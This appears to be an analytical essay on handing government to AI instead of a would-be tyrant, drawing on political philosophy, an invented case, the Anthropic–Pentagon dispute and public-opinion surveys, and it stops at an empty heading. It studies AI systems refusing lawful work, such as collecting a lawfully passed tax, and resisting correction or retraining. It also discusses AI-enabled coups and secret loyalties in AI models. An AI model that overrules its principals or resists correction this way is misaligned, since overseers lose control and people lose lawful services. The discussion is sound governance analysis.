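# Giving control to an AI rather than to a dangerous government: would people choose it, and would it be right?

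## The choice and the options it compares

AI systems may become so capable that whoever commands them can run an economy, an army and a police force with little help from other people. Some of the people, groups and governments that might command them would use them to oppress others, or to seize power and keep it. These are called human misusers. One proposed response is to let an AI with good values make the major decisions, rather than leave control with a dangerous government.

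People often confuse three questions about this proposal: whether the public would accept an AI ruler, whether it would govern better than the misuser, and whether governing better would give it any right to govern. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others. Many populations have accepted bad rulers, and governing competently doesn't give a conqueror the right to govern.

The proposal also combines withholding a powerful AI from someone who would misuse it with putting that AI in charge of a country. The first can be done without the second, so a reason to keep the AI from a tyrant is not by itself a reason to live under its rule.

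### The Calder case

Suppose a democracy elected a president, Calder, in a fair vote two years ago. Calder has since begun to ignore the courts, and the government still holds several journalists whom judges have ordered it to free. A company in the country has built the most powerful AI system in the world, which can plan military operations, monitor the whole population's communications and do most of the work of the civil service. Calder demands the system with no conditions on its use. An undemocratic rival state is some months away from building an equally powerful one. The company's directors have a few weeks to answer Calder.

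Much about the Calder case is uncertain, and no citizen has voted on any of it. Calder may yet leave office after losing the next election, and the rival may be slower than it looks. The directors do not know for sure whether their system is operator-aligned (it reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever that is) or value-aligned (it reliably acts on good values, even against its controllers' wishes).

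### How much to delegate

Giving an AI a role in government can mean anything from asking its opinion to obeying it. In the lightest role, the AI advises. A finance minister asks it what a tariff would do to food prices, then makes her own decision and is free to ignore the answer. In an executing role, the AI carries out what people have decided. The minister sets the tariff, and the AI drafts the regulation, collects the duty and looks for smugglers. A much larger step is to give the AI the final say in one domain. It then sets the tariff itself and no minister can overrule it, though the legislature could take the power back. At the far end, the AI has the final say over most major decisions, including war, policing and taxation, and perhaps over the rules for changing this arrangement.

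Calder wants an AI that only carries out decisions. A president with a tireless, obedient AI still makes every decision and gains the means to enforce them all. So how much an AI decides is a poor guide to the danger citizens face.

A handoff is a deliberate transfer to AI of the final say over major decisions. Advice and execution fall short of it. The test is what happens in a disagreement: if the minister and the AI want different tariffs and the minister prevails, there has been no handoff, however good the advice was. (If ministers follow the advice every time for twenty years, the distinction wears thin, but a minister can still say no.)

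In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI in stages. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He wants AI systems to prove themselves first on low-stakes work such as running a company. People would then make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. Only systems with "immense cognitive superiority" should take over most decisions, and only after strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, hold stable preferences, reason well about ethics and remain willing to revise their values.

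The directors in the Calder case could not run that programme in a few weeks. His essay is mainly about whether to hand off at all, and he leaves the timing open. But he says people should not hand off before they are sure that the AI is aligned, unless the alternative is worse. Anyone who wants the directors to put their system in charge now relies on that exception and has to show what the alternatives are and how bad each would be.

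Handoffs also differ in political form. Forethought's summary of a podcast conversation with Adelstein lists elected AI representatives, political rights for digital minds (AI systems with interests of their own) and a gradual drift of decisions away from people. Adelstein counts some gradual processes as handoffs because they would still involve definite decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. He also compares handoff with representative democracy, in which voters already delegate most decisions. The comparison is fair only if people can take the power back, as voters can by dismissing a representative. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this point and recommends that an early handoff be reversible through a legal process something like a constitutional convention. The podcast also covers the opposite choice, deliberately making the transfer binding. That would risk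 lock-in, in which nobody can change the values or the rulers any more.

### Takeover, and two senses of power

A takeover is the seizure of decisive power, by an AI or by humans using AI, without the agreement of the people who will live under it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and so disempower humanity. The wider sense is more useful for the Calder case because Calder is the person most likely to carry out a takeover there.

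Agreement separates a deliberate transfer of control from a takeover, and a kind ruler can come to power by takeover as easily as a cruel one. The same event can therefore be both. If the directors install their system as ruler overnight, they deliberately transfer control that was never theirs, which makes it a takeover for the citizens.

The word "power" is also ambiguous. Bales separates power over people, which is roughly the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not do, from power to achieve one's ends, which is the ability to take a broad range of actions. A researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of power to achieve her ends without taking any from her patients, who can also do more as a result. Even power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides on training and positions with the team's consent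 and for the players' good. He calls power over someone "domination" when it is illegitimate. Other philosophers define domination as being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

Bales uses these distinctions to show that humans do not necessarily lose power when AI systems gain it, because the systems may gain only the capacity to get things done. Arguing from AI systems' gains to human losses requires a further premise: that the systems would take scarce resources such as land and money from people, use their new capacities to control people, or remake the world in ways that leave less room for human lives.

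There is no such gap in a handoff. An AI with the final say over policing has power over people, because that power is what the handoff transfers. It is still an open question whether this power would be more like the coach's or a conqueror's. Leaving a state is harder than quitting the coach's team.

Bales also names two other ways people could lose power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing meaningful things. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He defines disenfranchisement for the species as a whole, so even the whims of a single human dictator count as human influence. If Calder became dictator for life, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, although everyone else in the country would have lost their say. "Keeping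 humans in control" can therefore describe a democracy or a tyranny, and Bales remarks in a note that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. His distinctions apply to a handoff, but his forecasts do not, because he assumes AI systems that do not care whether humans flourish.

### The options

The directors in the Calder case have more to choose from than a tyrant and a wise, kind machine, and three of their options leave humans in command. If the choice were only between the tyrant and the machine, most of the argument would already be settled.

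The present government could control the system. Calder would then have something that carries out orders and never resigns or leaks, with the courts already weakened. But the government also includes a legislature, a civil service and scheduled elections, and some of these might still restrain a president. Much of the disagreement is about how much they would restrain a president who commands such a system.

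The rival state could take control first. The directors do not choose this outcome directly, but they make it more likely if they refuse Calder and nobody else in the country can use the system in time. The citizens would then face a foreign government that they never elected and cannot remove, and Calder's side will emphasize this.

A small private group could also keep the system and use it to rule. In the Calder case, that group would be the directors, who may have good intentions. But no one has given them a mandate, and an AI that does whatever they intend would give them the same power it would have given Calder.

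The alternative to these is the handoff. A complete handoff would put the company's system above the president, courts and legislature. A narrower one might give it the final say in a single domain, such as command of the armed forces, so that no president could use them against the public. Bentham's Bulldog suggests another version, in which several AI systems from different companies must all agree on a plan before it goes ahead, so that no one company's values prevail.

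A choice between a human misuser and an AI ruler leaves out at least three other options. The directors could withhold the system from everyone, including themselves, and leave the country's institutions to deal with Calder as they would have without it. They could share control, so that any major use of the system requires the consent of, for instance, the supreme court and both parties in the legislature, or of several countries. Or they could delay the decision by finishing the system slowly or locking it away until the next election. Calder's police may seize a withheld system, shared control can end in deadlock or capture, and delay uses up the months-long lead over the rival. But none of these options requires anyone to accept an AI as ruler.

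Withholding has a real precedent, though a much milder one. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted the AI model Claude for "all lawful purposes", and its developer, Anthropic, objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology, and days later labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The label in effect barred Anthropic from government contracts, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Judge Rita Lin first blocked the label temporarily, then ruled it unlawful on 27 August. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain under a different statute, as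 PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reported.

The dispute was about what a company must sell, not about putting Claude in charge. But it shows how quickly a government can find legal means to act against a developer that withholds something. The Pentagon's objection that a private contractor should not set limits on what the government does also applies to the Calder case. That objection is strongest against a developer that defies a lawful government, and it weakens as the government stops obeying its own courts.

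The directors should put an AI in charge only if doing so is better than their best alternative, taking into account the chance that each option fails. It isn't enough that the AI would rule better than Calder. The handoff could fail too, because police who could seize a system the directors withheld could also seize one they had put in charge, and the army might ignore the AI's orders.

### The right to rule

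Even if one option is best, nobody might have the right to impose it. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) describe the general question as one about "why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do". Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber instead used the word for people's belief in the authority of those who rule them, which an opinion poll could measure. Effective propaganda could also create that belief, which is a good reason to distinguish people's acceptance of a ruler from the ruler's right to rule.

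Philosophers disagree more about whether ruling well is also separate from the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out several positions. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if its social order promotes freedom from domination for all citizens, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On this view, a state can have just laws but no right to impose them. John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate without being just, but that just ones are always legitimate. Joseph Raz's account is probably the most favourable to an AI ruler. He held that one party normally has authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A wise enough AI might meet that condition through its wisdom alone.

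Theorists of democracy disagree in the same way. On the instrumental view, only the quality of its results justifies democracy, so the evidence that matters is of the kind Amartya Sen offers when he observes that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* presents Richard Arneson's argument that political power is power over other people, and that only protecting those people's interests or rights can justify it. Someone who holds this view and becomes convinced that an AI would protect people better has no further reason to insist on elections. Bentham's Bulldog finds the instrumental view plausible but says he cannot argue for it at length.

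On the procedural view, an equal say matters in itself, whatever the results. Peter Singer argues that when people disagree about how to arrange their shared life, each person who insists on their own way is in a sense claiming to be dictator over it, and an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. Citizens under a faultless AI would lose their equal say, even if every decision were the one they wanted.

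Most philosophers think results matter, and David Estlund considers both results and what citizens could accept. He argues that democratic procedures have authority because they do better than chance and, among the systems that all reasonable citizens could accept, are the most reliable at reaching good decisions. Under his test, the directors in the Calder case could prove that their system makes better decisions than any parliament and still have no right to install it, because reasonable citizens might refuse to be governed that way.

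## Who controls a controllable AI, and whether it can refuse them

A controllable AI is one that identifiable people can direct, correct or switch off. If those people can tell it what to do, someone who distrusts Calder and would rather live under the AI is in effect choosing to live under them. An AI that nobody can direct is no longer controllable, and how well people would live under it depends on whether its values are good and stay good.

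An operator-aligned AI is only as good as its controllers. A value-aligned AI would resist bad controllers, but it might also resist good ones who had noticed a mistake in its values. Current systems are a mixture, since developers train them to follow instructions but refuse some.

The dilemma is slightly less severe because directing an AI, correcting it and switching it off are separate powers that different people could hold. A court that could only switch the system off would have far less power than a president who could give it orders. But once hospitals and the electricity grid depended on the system, the court could threaten a shutdown to get almost anything it wanted. The power to correct an AI matters most over time, because whoever retrains it decides how it will behave from then on.

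### Dividing control

The essay *Alignment is not enough* imagines a company, Onus, whose AI can do any computer-based work about as well as a person and reliably does what Onus intends. The author thinks Onus should not control it alone for long, because nobody elected its shareholders and its leaders would find it hard not to use that much power. In the story, they first ask the AI for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases. Health systems are slow to adopt the treatments, so the leaders press officials, using a few minor threats. Then they turn to wealth inequality, because it makes people ill, and soon they are helping their preferred candidate into office. The story is invented, but the directors in the Calder case would begin with a better excuse for using their power than Onus's leaders had.

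One proposal is to give the AI to a council of large states, such as the US and China, with each holding part of a secret key. The AI would work only on tasks that every member approved. The members would probably approve cancer research but not military uses.

Choosing an AI under divided keys still means choosing the people who hold the keys. It is a better choice than a single controller, because anyone who wants to misuse the AI has to win over or coerce every holder. The drawback is that any one holder can block a use that all the others need. The keys protect only the system they lock, not against another system that Calder or the rival state might build, and they protect little once the council has approved a task as broad as running the police. The author points out that states would have to set up such a council before the AI exists, since a company's lead might last only months.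 The directors have a few weeks, so at best they could improvise a domestic version with judges and party leaders.

A different weakness is that citizens can't object to secret instructions. If the developer publishes a constitution, a document setting out how its AI should behave, outsiders can compare the AI's conduct with what the developer promised. But someone still has to write the document, someone can amend it, and publishing it doesn't prove that the training worked. A constitution for the public version of an AI also may not cover the version a government uses. Anthropic has supplied US national-security agencies with a separate line of models, Claude Gov, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

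Requiring several AI systems to agree, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, helps if the systems are independent. But systems that different companies trained on similar data with similar methods may share blind spots, and one government can put pressure on every company within its borders. If Calder needs only one system to agree, five competing AIs give him five chances to get that agreement. Having several systems is a safeguard only if all of them must agree and somebody can enforce that rule against him.

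### Why an obedient AI concentrates power

One argument holds that operator-aligned AI is dangerous in itself because it obeys its operators. If such an AI is far more capable than any person, it makes its operators far more powerful than anyone else. They may use that power well at first, but people change, and operators retire, die or lose their positions to others. Sooner or later the AI will help someone who wants to use it to entrench themselves.

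The risk from bad operators accumulates over time. The danger that an AI has bad goals of its own is greatest while developers are still learning how to instil good ones, and it should fall once they succeed, but the danger from bad operators lasts for as long as operators have the AI. If the chance of a successful power grab were 2 per cent each year, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be about 64 per cent. This assumes a constant risk, which good institutions might reduce. But a single success would be enough if those who seized power could keep it permanently.

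Reserving the AI for elected leaders and regulating how they use it would not remove the problem. If a leader ignored the regulations, the AI would not resist, so other people would have to stop someone it had made much stronger than them. An operator-aligned AI in Calder's hands would be like an army that obeyed him even when the constitution forbade it.

One conclusion is that democracies should not aim for operator-aligned AI. They might instead build systems that resist capture by any individual, much as a university with academic freedom resists a minister who wants particular findings, or a constitutional court resists a president. But a system independent enough to resist Calder has goals that its makers may have got wrong, and it may be harder to outvote, replace or ignore than the people who make up universities and courts.

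The forum essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* reaches the starker conclusion that whoever controls an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far beyond human ability, would decide whether democracy survives. Suppose that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first ASI, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president orders the army to capture the data centres, the ASI can defeat the army. If Congress passes a law demanding that DARPA give up control, DARPA can refuse. According to the essay, the controller would have this power whether a democracy or a dictatorship built the system, and even if the system did exactly what its controllers intended.

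The author allows for two ways out. In one, AI progresses slowly and control stays widely spread, so that no new generation of systems can overpower all the copies of the previous one. In the other, the ASI itself protects liberal democracy and refuses orders that violate people's rights. But an ASI that nobody can talk out of protecting democracy also can't be fixed if its designers made a mistake. The author adds that such an ASI might block better forms of government that nobody has thought of yet.

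A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* objected that the argument assumes one actor gains uncontested control before anyone can respond, when dozens of serious developers are racing in several rival countries. The commenter added that the US had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not turn it into stable government. People could have made the same prediction about nuclear weapons, and what followed was dangerous but not totalitarian. A programme head who tried to seize power would also depend on colleagues, who might defect, leak or sabotage the attempt.

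I find the point about rival developers hard to dismiss as a reply to the claim about a global dictatorship.

It does less for Calder's citizens, because several great powers could hold each other in check while each ruled its own people through AI. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker, since they can't be used to police a city. The points about Iraq and disloyal colleagues hold only if rulers still need other people's cooperation, which capable AI might change.

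### Staff who can disobey

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain this change in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and technicians to keep things running. These people can refuse, stall or leak, and a plotter who expects them to may not try. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader can replace these people with systems that won't refuse.

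The report describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A head of state could openly deploy systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that survives testing and spreads as other institutions adopt the system. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup against opponents without comparable systems.

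Suppose Calder orders the police to clear a square full of protesters. If the police are ten thousand human officers, he can't be sure how many will obey, and because each officer is watching the others, a few refusals can become hundreds within an hour. If they are copies of one AI, there is in effect a single decision, which the developer largely made during training, so either nearly all the copies clear the square or nearly all of them refuse. Automation therefore moves the check that disobedience provides from thousands of officers to whoever trains the system, though it doesn't have to weaken that check.

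Calder doesn't need to automate everything, either. He can keep the officers who would obey anyway and replace the rest.

### Refusal as a middle course

Refusal is a middle course between obeying Calder and replacing him. The AI declines to take part in an act but does not take over the decision. Anthropic asks for this in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The constitution tells Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to withhold its help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks for it. Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people gained it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Anthropic also lists a few things that Claude must never do, however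 good the argument for them seems, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is less specific about seizures of power. In the versions published in late 2025, OpenAI said that humanity should control how people use AI, and promised not to let its models be used for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. These commitments cover much of what a usurper would want an AI to do. Anthropic's tests of legitimacy go further, but they also give the model more room to misjudge a government.

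Both companies want their models to be able to refuse without actively resisting. Anthropic forbids Claude to help with a coup but doesn't tell it to prevent coups by any means available. If Anthropic's leadership committed serious misconduct, or someone stole the model, Claude should stop helping and become passive, and should not deceive people, sabotage their work or try to escape. OpenAI likewise doesn't want its models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative.

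This avoids some of the danger of an AI that nobody can correct, but it also limits how much protection refusal can give. If Calder gains control of the system and the people who know how to train it, he can train the refusals out. Refusals that no controller could remove would prevent this, but they might make a mistake permanent.

Developers could take a middle course by making it slow and conspicuous to remove a refusal, for instance by requiring several institutions to approve any retraining and letting outside auditors inspect the result. Requiring joint approval may be more useful for retraining than for everyday tasks, because a deadlock over retraining would leave the system as it was rather than leave work undone.

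### Obedience to law

An AI that can refuse orders needs a standard for what to refuse, and using the developer's values is contentious. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose using the law instead. They want developers to design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including at least the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when the people they work for tell them to. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would loyally break the law for those people. O'Keefe and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that do government work, where officials could use henchmen against the public.

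The law has advantages over a company's list of values. Legislatures make it in public, courts settle disputes about it, and voters can have it changed. In the Calder case, judges have ordered the government to free the journalists, so a law-following AI would refuse to guard them, and the directors would not have had to decide anything about journalists.

But the AI must still have some way to determine what the law is. Calder has a reason to capture the courts if the AI follows them, but he doesn't need to if it follows the government's lawyers. Rulers can also change the law to suit themselves. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, and an AI that followed each new statute would have served him. To avoid this, the AI would need a rule for which changes count, such as requiring that legislators voted freely. It would then have to judge legitimacy,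 which obedience to law was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sometimes the law is out of date. Legislators who wrote surveillance laws for human analysts could assume that nobody could read everyone's messages. A government with powerful AI can read them all, perhaps without breaking any of those laws.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That gap was one of the two main issues between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. By then US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude for more than a year, and the terms already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to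 drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. On the 26th Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

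The government argues that elections give it the right to decide. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared in court that the company's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for the company's response in the middle of an operation.

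Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

These positions are closer than the public statements suggest, since both sides accepted that the department could buy from someone else. Hegseth said it had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may attach conditions that the law doesn't impose, and what the government may do to a supplier that insists on them. Anthropic makes a good point about outdated surveillance law, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to act. Until Congress does, a company's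 directors or an administration's lawyers will set the limit, and both are poor substitutes for a legislature.

Claude's ability to refuse played a smaller part in the dispute than one might expect. The two limits were promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The refusals the government cited occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them.

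The two courts drew opposite conclusions about the government's response. In California, Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. She thought the government's conduct undercut its claim that Anthropic was a danger. The government had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

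The appeals court in Washington reviewed the separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend that designation because it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but that the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

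The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court still found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had given updates less weight because the department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon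 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Her distinction between open refusal and sabotage matters for any AI that refuses, because an operator can plan around refusals announced in advance but not around a system that pretends to comply. The majority's reasoning gives less weight to that distinction, since it treated the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason to exclude Claude. That gives developers who want military contracts a reason to build models that refuse less.

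On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

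On 20 November, Michael still told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description of the terms is much broader than the two limits in the California court's record. He also said that the department was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

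### When refusal becomes rule

The Pentagon lost a supplier it valued when Anthropic refused, but it could still use AI for both disputed purposes. As long as a government can turn to another vendor or its own staff, one AI's refusal is closer to a conscientious objector's than to a veto, so it offers citizens little protection. Calder would be stopped only if most of the systems that could do his work refused and he had too few willing people to do it without them.

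Refusal that widespread is a form of power. Suppose AI systems do nine-tenths of the civil service's work, and all of them decline to collect a tax the legislature has lawfully passed because they judge it unfair. Nobody collects the tax. The test for a handoff is who prevails in a disagreement, so the systems have the final say over that tax, although nobody deliberately gave it to them and they have never issued an order. Hegseth's complaint about a veto fits this case much better than it fitted a single company with two conditions and many competitors.

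A veto still gives an AI less power than full rule would. An AI that can only refuse requests can't start a war or write a tax code, and nobody thinks constitutional courts govern a country because they can strike down its laws. But the difference shrinks as people come to depend on the AI for essentials. If it stops paying pensions until parliament changes a law, it is using a threat to make policy, and a court that controlled the off switch could do much the same. The AI would also be taking sides if it refused Calder's requests but carried out the same requests for his opponents.

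The extent to which an AI rules by refusing therefore depends partly on its grounds for refusing and on whether it makes demands. Voters have more power over their government if the AI refuses to help cancel an election, but less if it refuses to collect a lawful tax. In the Calder case, a system that won't guard unlawfully held journalists has refused one act. If it withheld all government services until Calder resigned, it would be deposing him, even if all it did was refuse.

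The list of refusals also needs to be written by someone with the standing to do it. If three companies train nearly all the capable systems and agree on what those systems won't do, they have written something like a constitutional amendment without a vote. A legislature could instead set a short list in advance and make it hard to change, so that a president with a bare majority couldn't remove the ban on AI helping him stay in office. It would still be unclear who could rightfully authorise such a list. The directors have only a few weeks and no legislature they can count on, so they would be writing it themselves.

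## Whether people would choose to be governed by an AI

The directors in the Calder case could commission an opinion poll before they answer him, since a poll takes only days. It would have to separate three attitudes that people easily confuse: trust in a chatbot, dislike of politicians, and willingness to give an AI the final say over major decisions. Someone may let a chatbot explain her tax bill and think her representatives are crooks, but still want people to set the tax rate. Pollsters have often measured the first two attitudes but have measured the third much less, and hardly ever with a ruler like Calder as the alternative.

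### Trust in chatbots

The most widely quoted figures come from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project. In each survey, about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's answers. The Project has published one of its main results in two incompatible forms. *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and that 37 per cent agree AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Democracy and AI* says instead that 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives.

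The second version is almost certainly a slip, with the 58 per cent taken from a question about trust. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the survey's fourth round, held in May 2025 with just over a thousand people, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent said the same of elected officials. In the same round, 38 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* gives 38 per cent again for the sixth round, in August 2025, and says the result has held steady in every round.

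The first version is also imprecise, because participants rated chatbots and officials separately rather than choosing between them. If 58 per cent trust their chatbot and only 28 per cent trust their officials, at least 30 per cent must trust the chatbot and not the officials. The share who trust the chatbot more could be higher, because someone who trusts both may still trust the chatbot more.

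Trusting a chatbot to act in your best interests is also very different from wanting it to rule. A chatbot that helps someone write a job application is working for that person alone, whereas a government has to decide between people whose interests conflict, such as when it taxes some people to pay for a hospital that others will use. Participants may be accurately reporting that an assistant has been useful to them.

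Across the 2025 surveys, 55 per cent of respondents trusted AI chatbots, while about 34 per cent trusted AI companies. For a controllable AI, the lower figure is probably more relevant, because people governed by it would in effect be governed by whoever can retrain it.

The participants are not typical of their countries either. In a later round, two-thirds were under 35, and all had reliable internet access and had signed up with Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. An ordinary poll of Americans in February gave very different results: 58 per cent said they did not trust AI much or at all, while 35 per cent said they trusted it at least a fair amount (YouGov, 2026). The questions differ as well as the samples, because "AI" brings to mind job losses and fake videos as well as the chatbot on one's phone. Neither survey is a reliable measure of the public's general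 view of AI.

A third figure from the Global Dialogues seems closest to measuring support for a handoff. *Democracy and AI* reports that 28 per cent of participants agreed that an AI should set aside existing rules and authorities when it works out that doing so would bring better results. That would be striking support for an AI that nobody could overrule, but the figure may be misplaced too, since it appears beside the misplaced 58 per cent and equals the share who said they trusted elected officials. Even if it is right, participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a general statement, and the statement assumes that the outcome would be better.

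### Thinking an AI would decide better, and wanting it to decide

In the ninth round of the Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Of these, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when the project asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI deciding on their behalf, and 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

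The 3.7 per cent figure shows that very few people want an AI to govern for its own sake, but it doesn't settle whether most people would accept such a government, particularly if the alternative were worse. The question asked people for their ideal, which was to decide for themselves with good advice. Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide on their behalf, yet every representative democracy works that way and most people put up with it.

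A better guide is a question in which the project asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many endorsed the explanation that humans should decide because the decisions affect them and not the AI, which is close to the procedural view of democracy. Someone with a purely instrumental view who accepted the question's premise would have had no reason to say "never".

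Some participants probably did not accept the premise that the machine is more accurate, since it is hard to set aside every worry about who built it. About a third of participants did not rule out letting an AI make the rules, though some of them may just have been unsure. I would give that third more weight than the 3.7 per cent in the Calder case, because its citizens would not be choosing their ideal.

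Smaller steps attract more support. In the same round, 30.6 per cent were comfortable with AI writing their arguments for them, and 26.6 per cent would let it represent those arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would send it to a meeting in their place. A third would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than sit through a longer meeting in person. Such an AI may have the final say over a small matter, and people accepted it to save time. Nearly half also said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything, and people who feel this way may not think they are giving up much by letting an AI decide.

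When money or medical treatment is at stake, though, about eight in ten respondents in the sixth round preferred a system that asks permission before it acts, even if that makes it slower.

Earlier European surveys seem to show more enthusiasm. In January 2019 the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in the UK, Spain, Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and the Netherlands. A quarter preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). In 2021 the same centre asked people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm, and 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support was highest in Spain, at about two-thirds, while about two-thirds of people in the UK were opposed.

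The two surveys used different questions and covered different countries, so their results do not show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 question also described something much weaker than giving control to an AI, because an algorithm that holds some of the seats in a parliament can be outvoted. An angry voter might like that idea mainly because it gets rid of some politicians. Both surveys were conducted before ChatGPT was released, when few respondents had talked to a capable AI system.

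### Polls about human control

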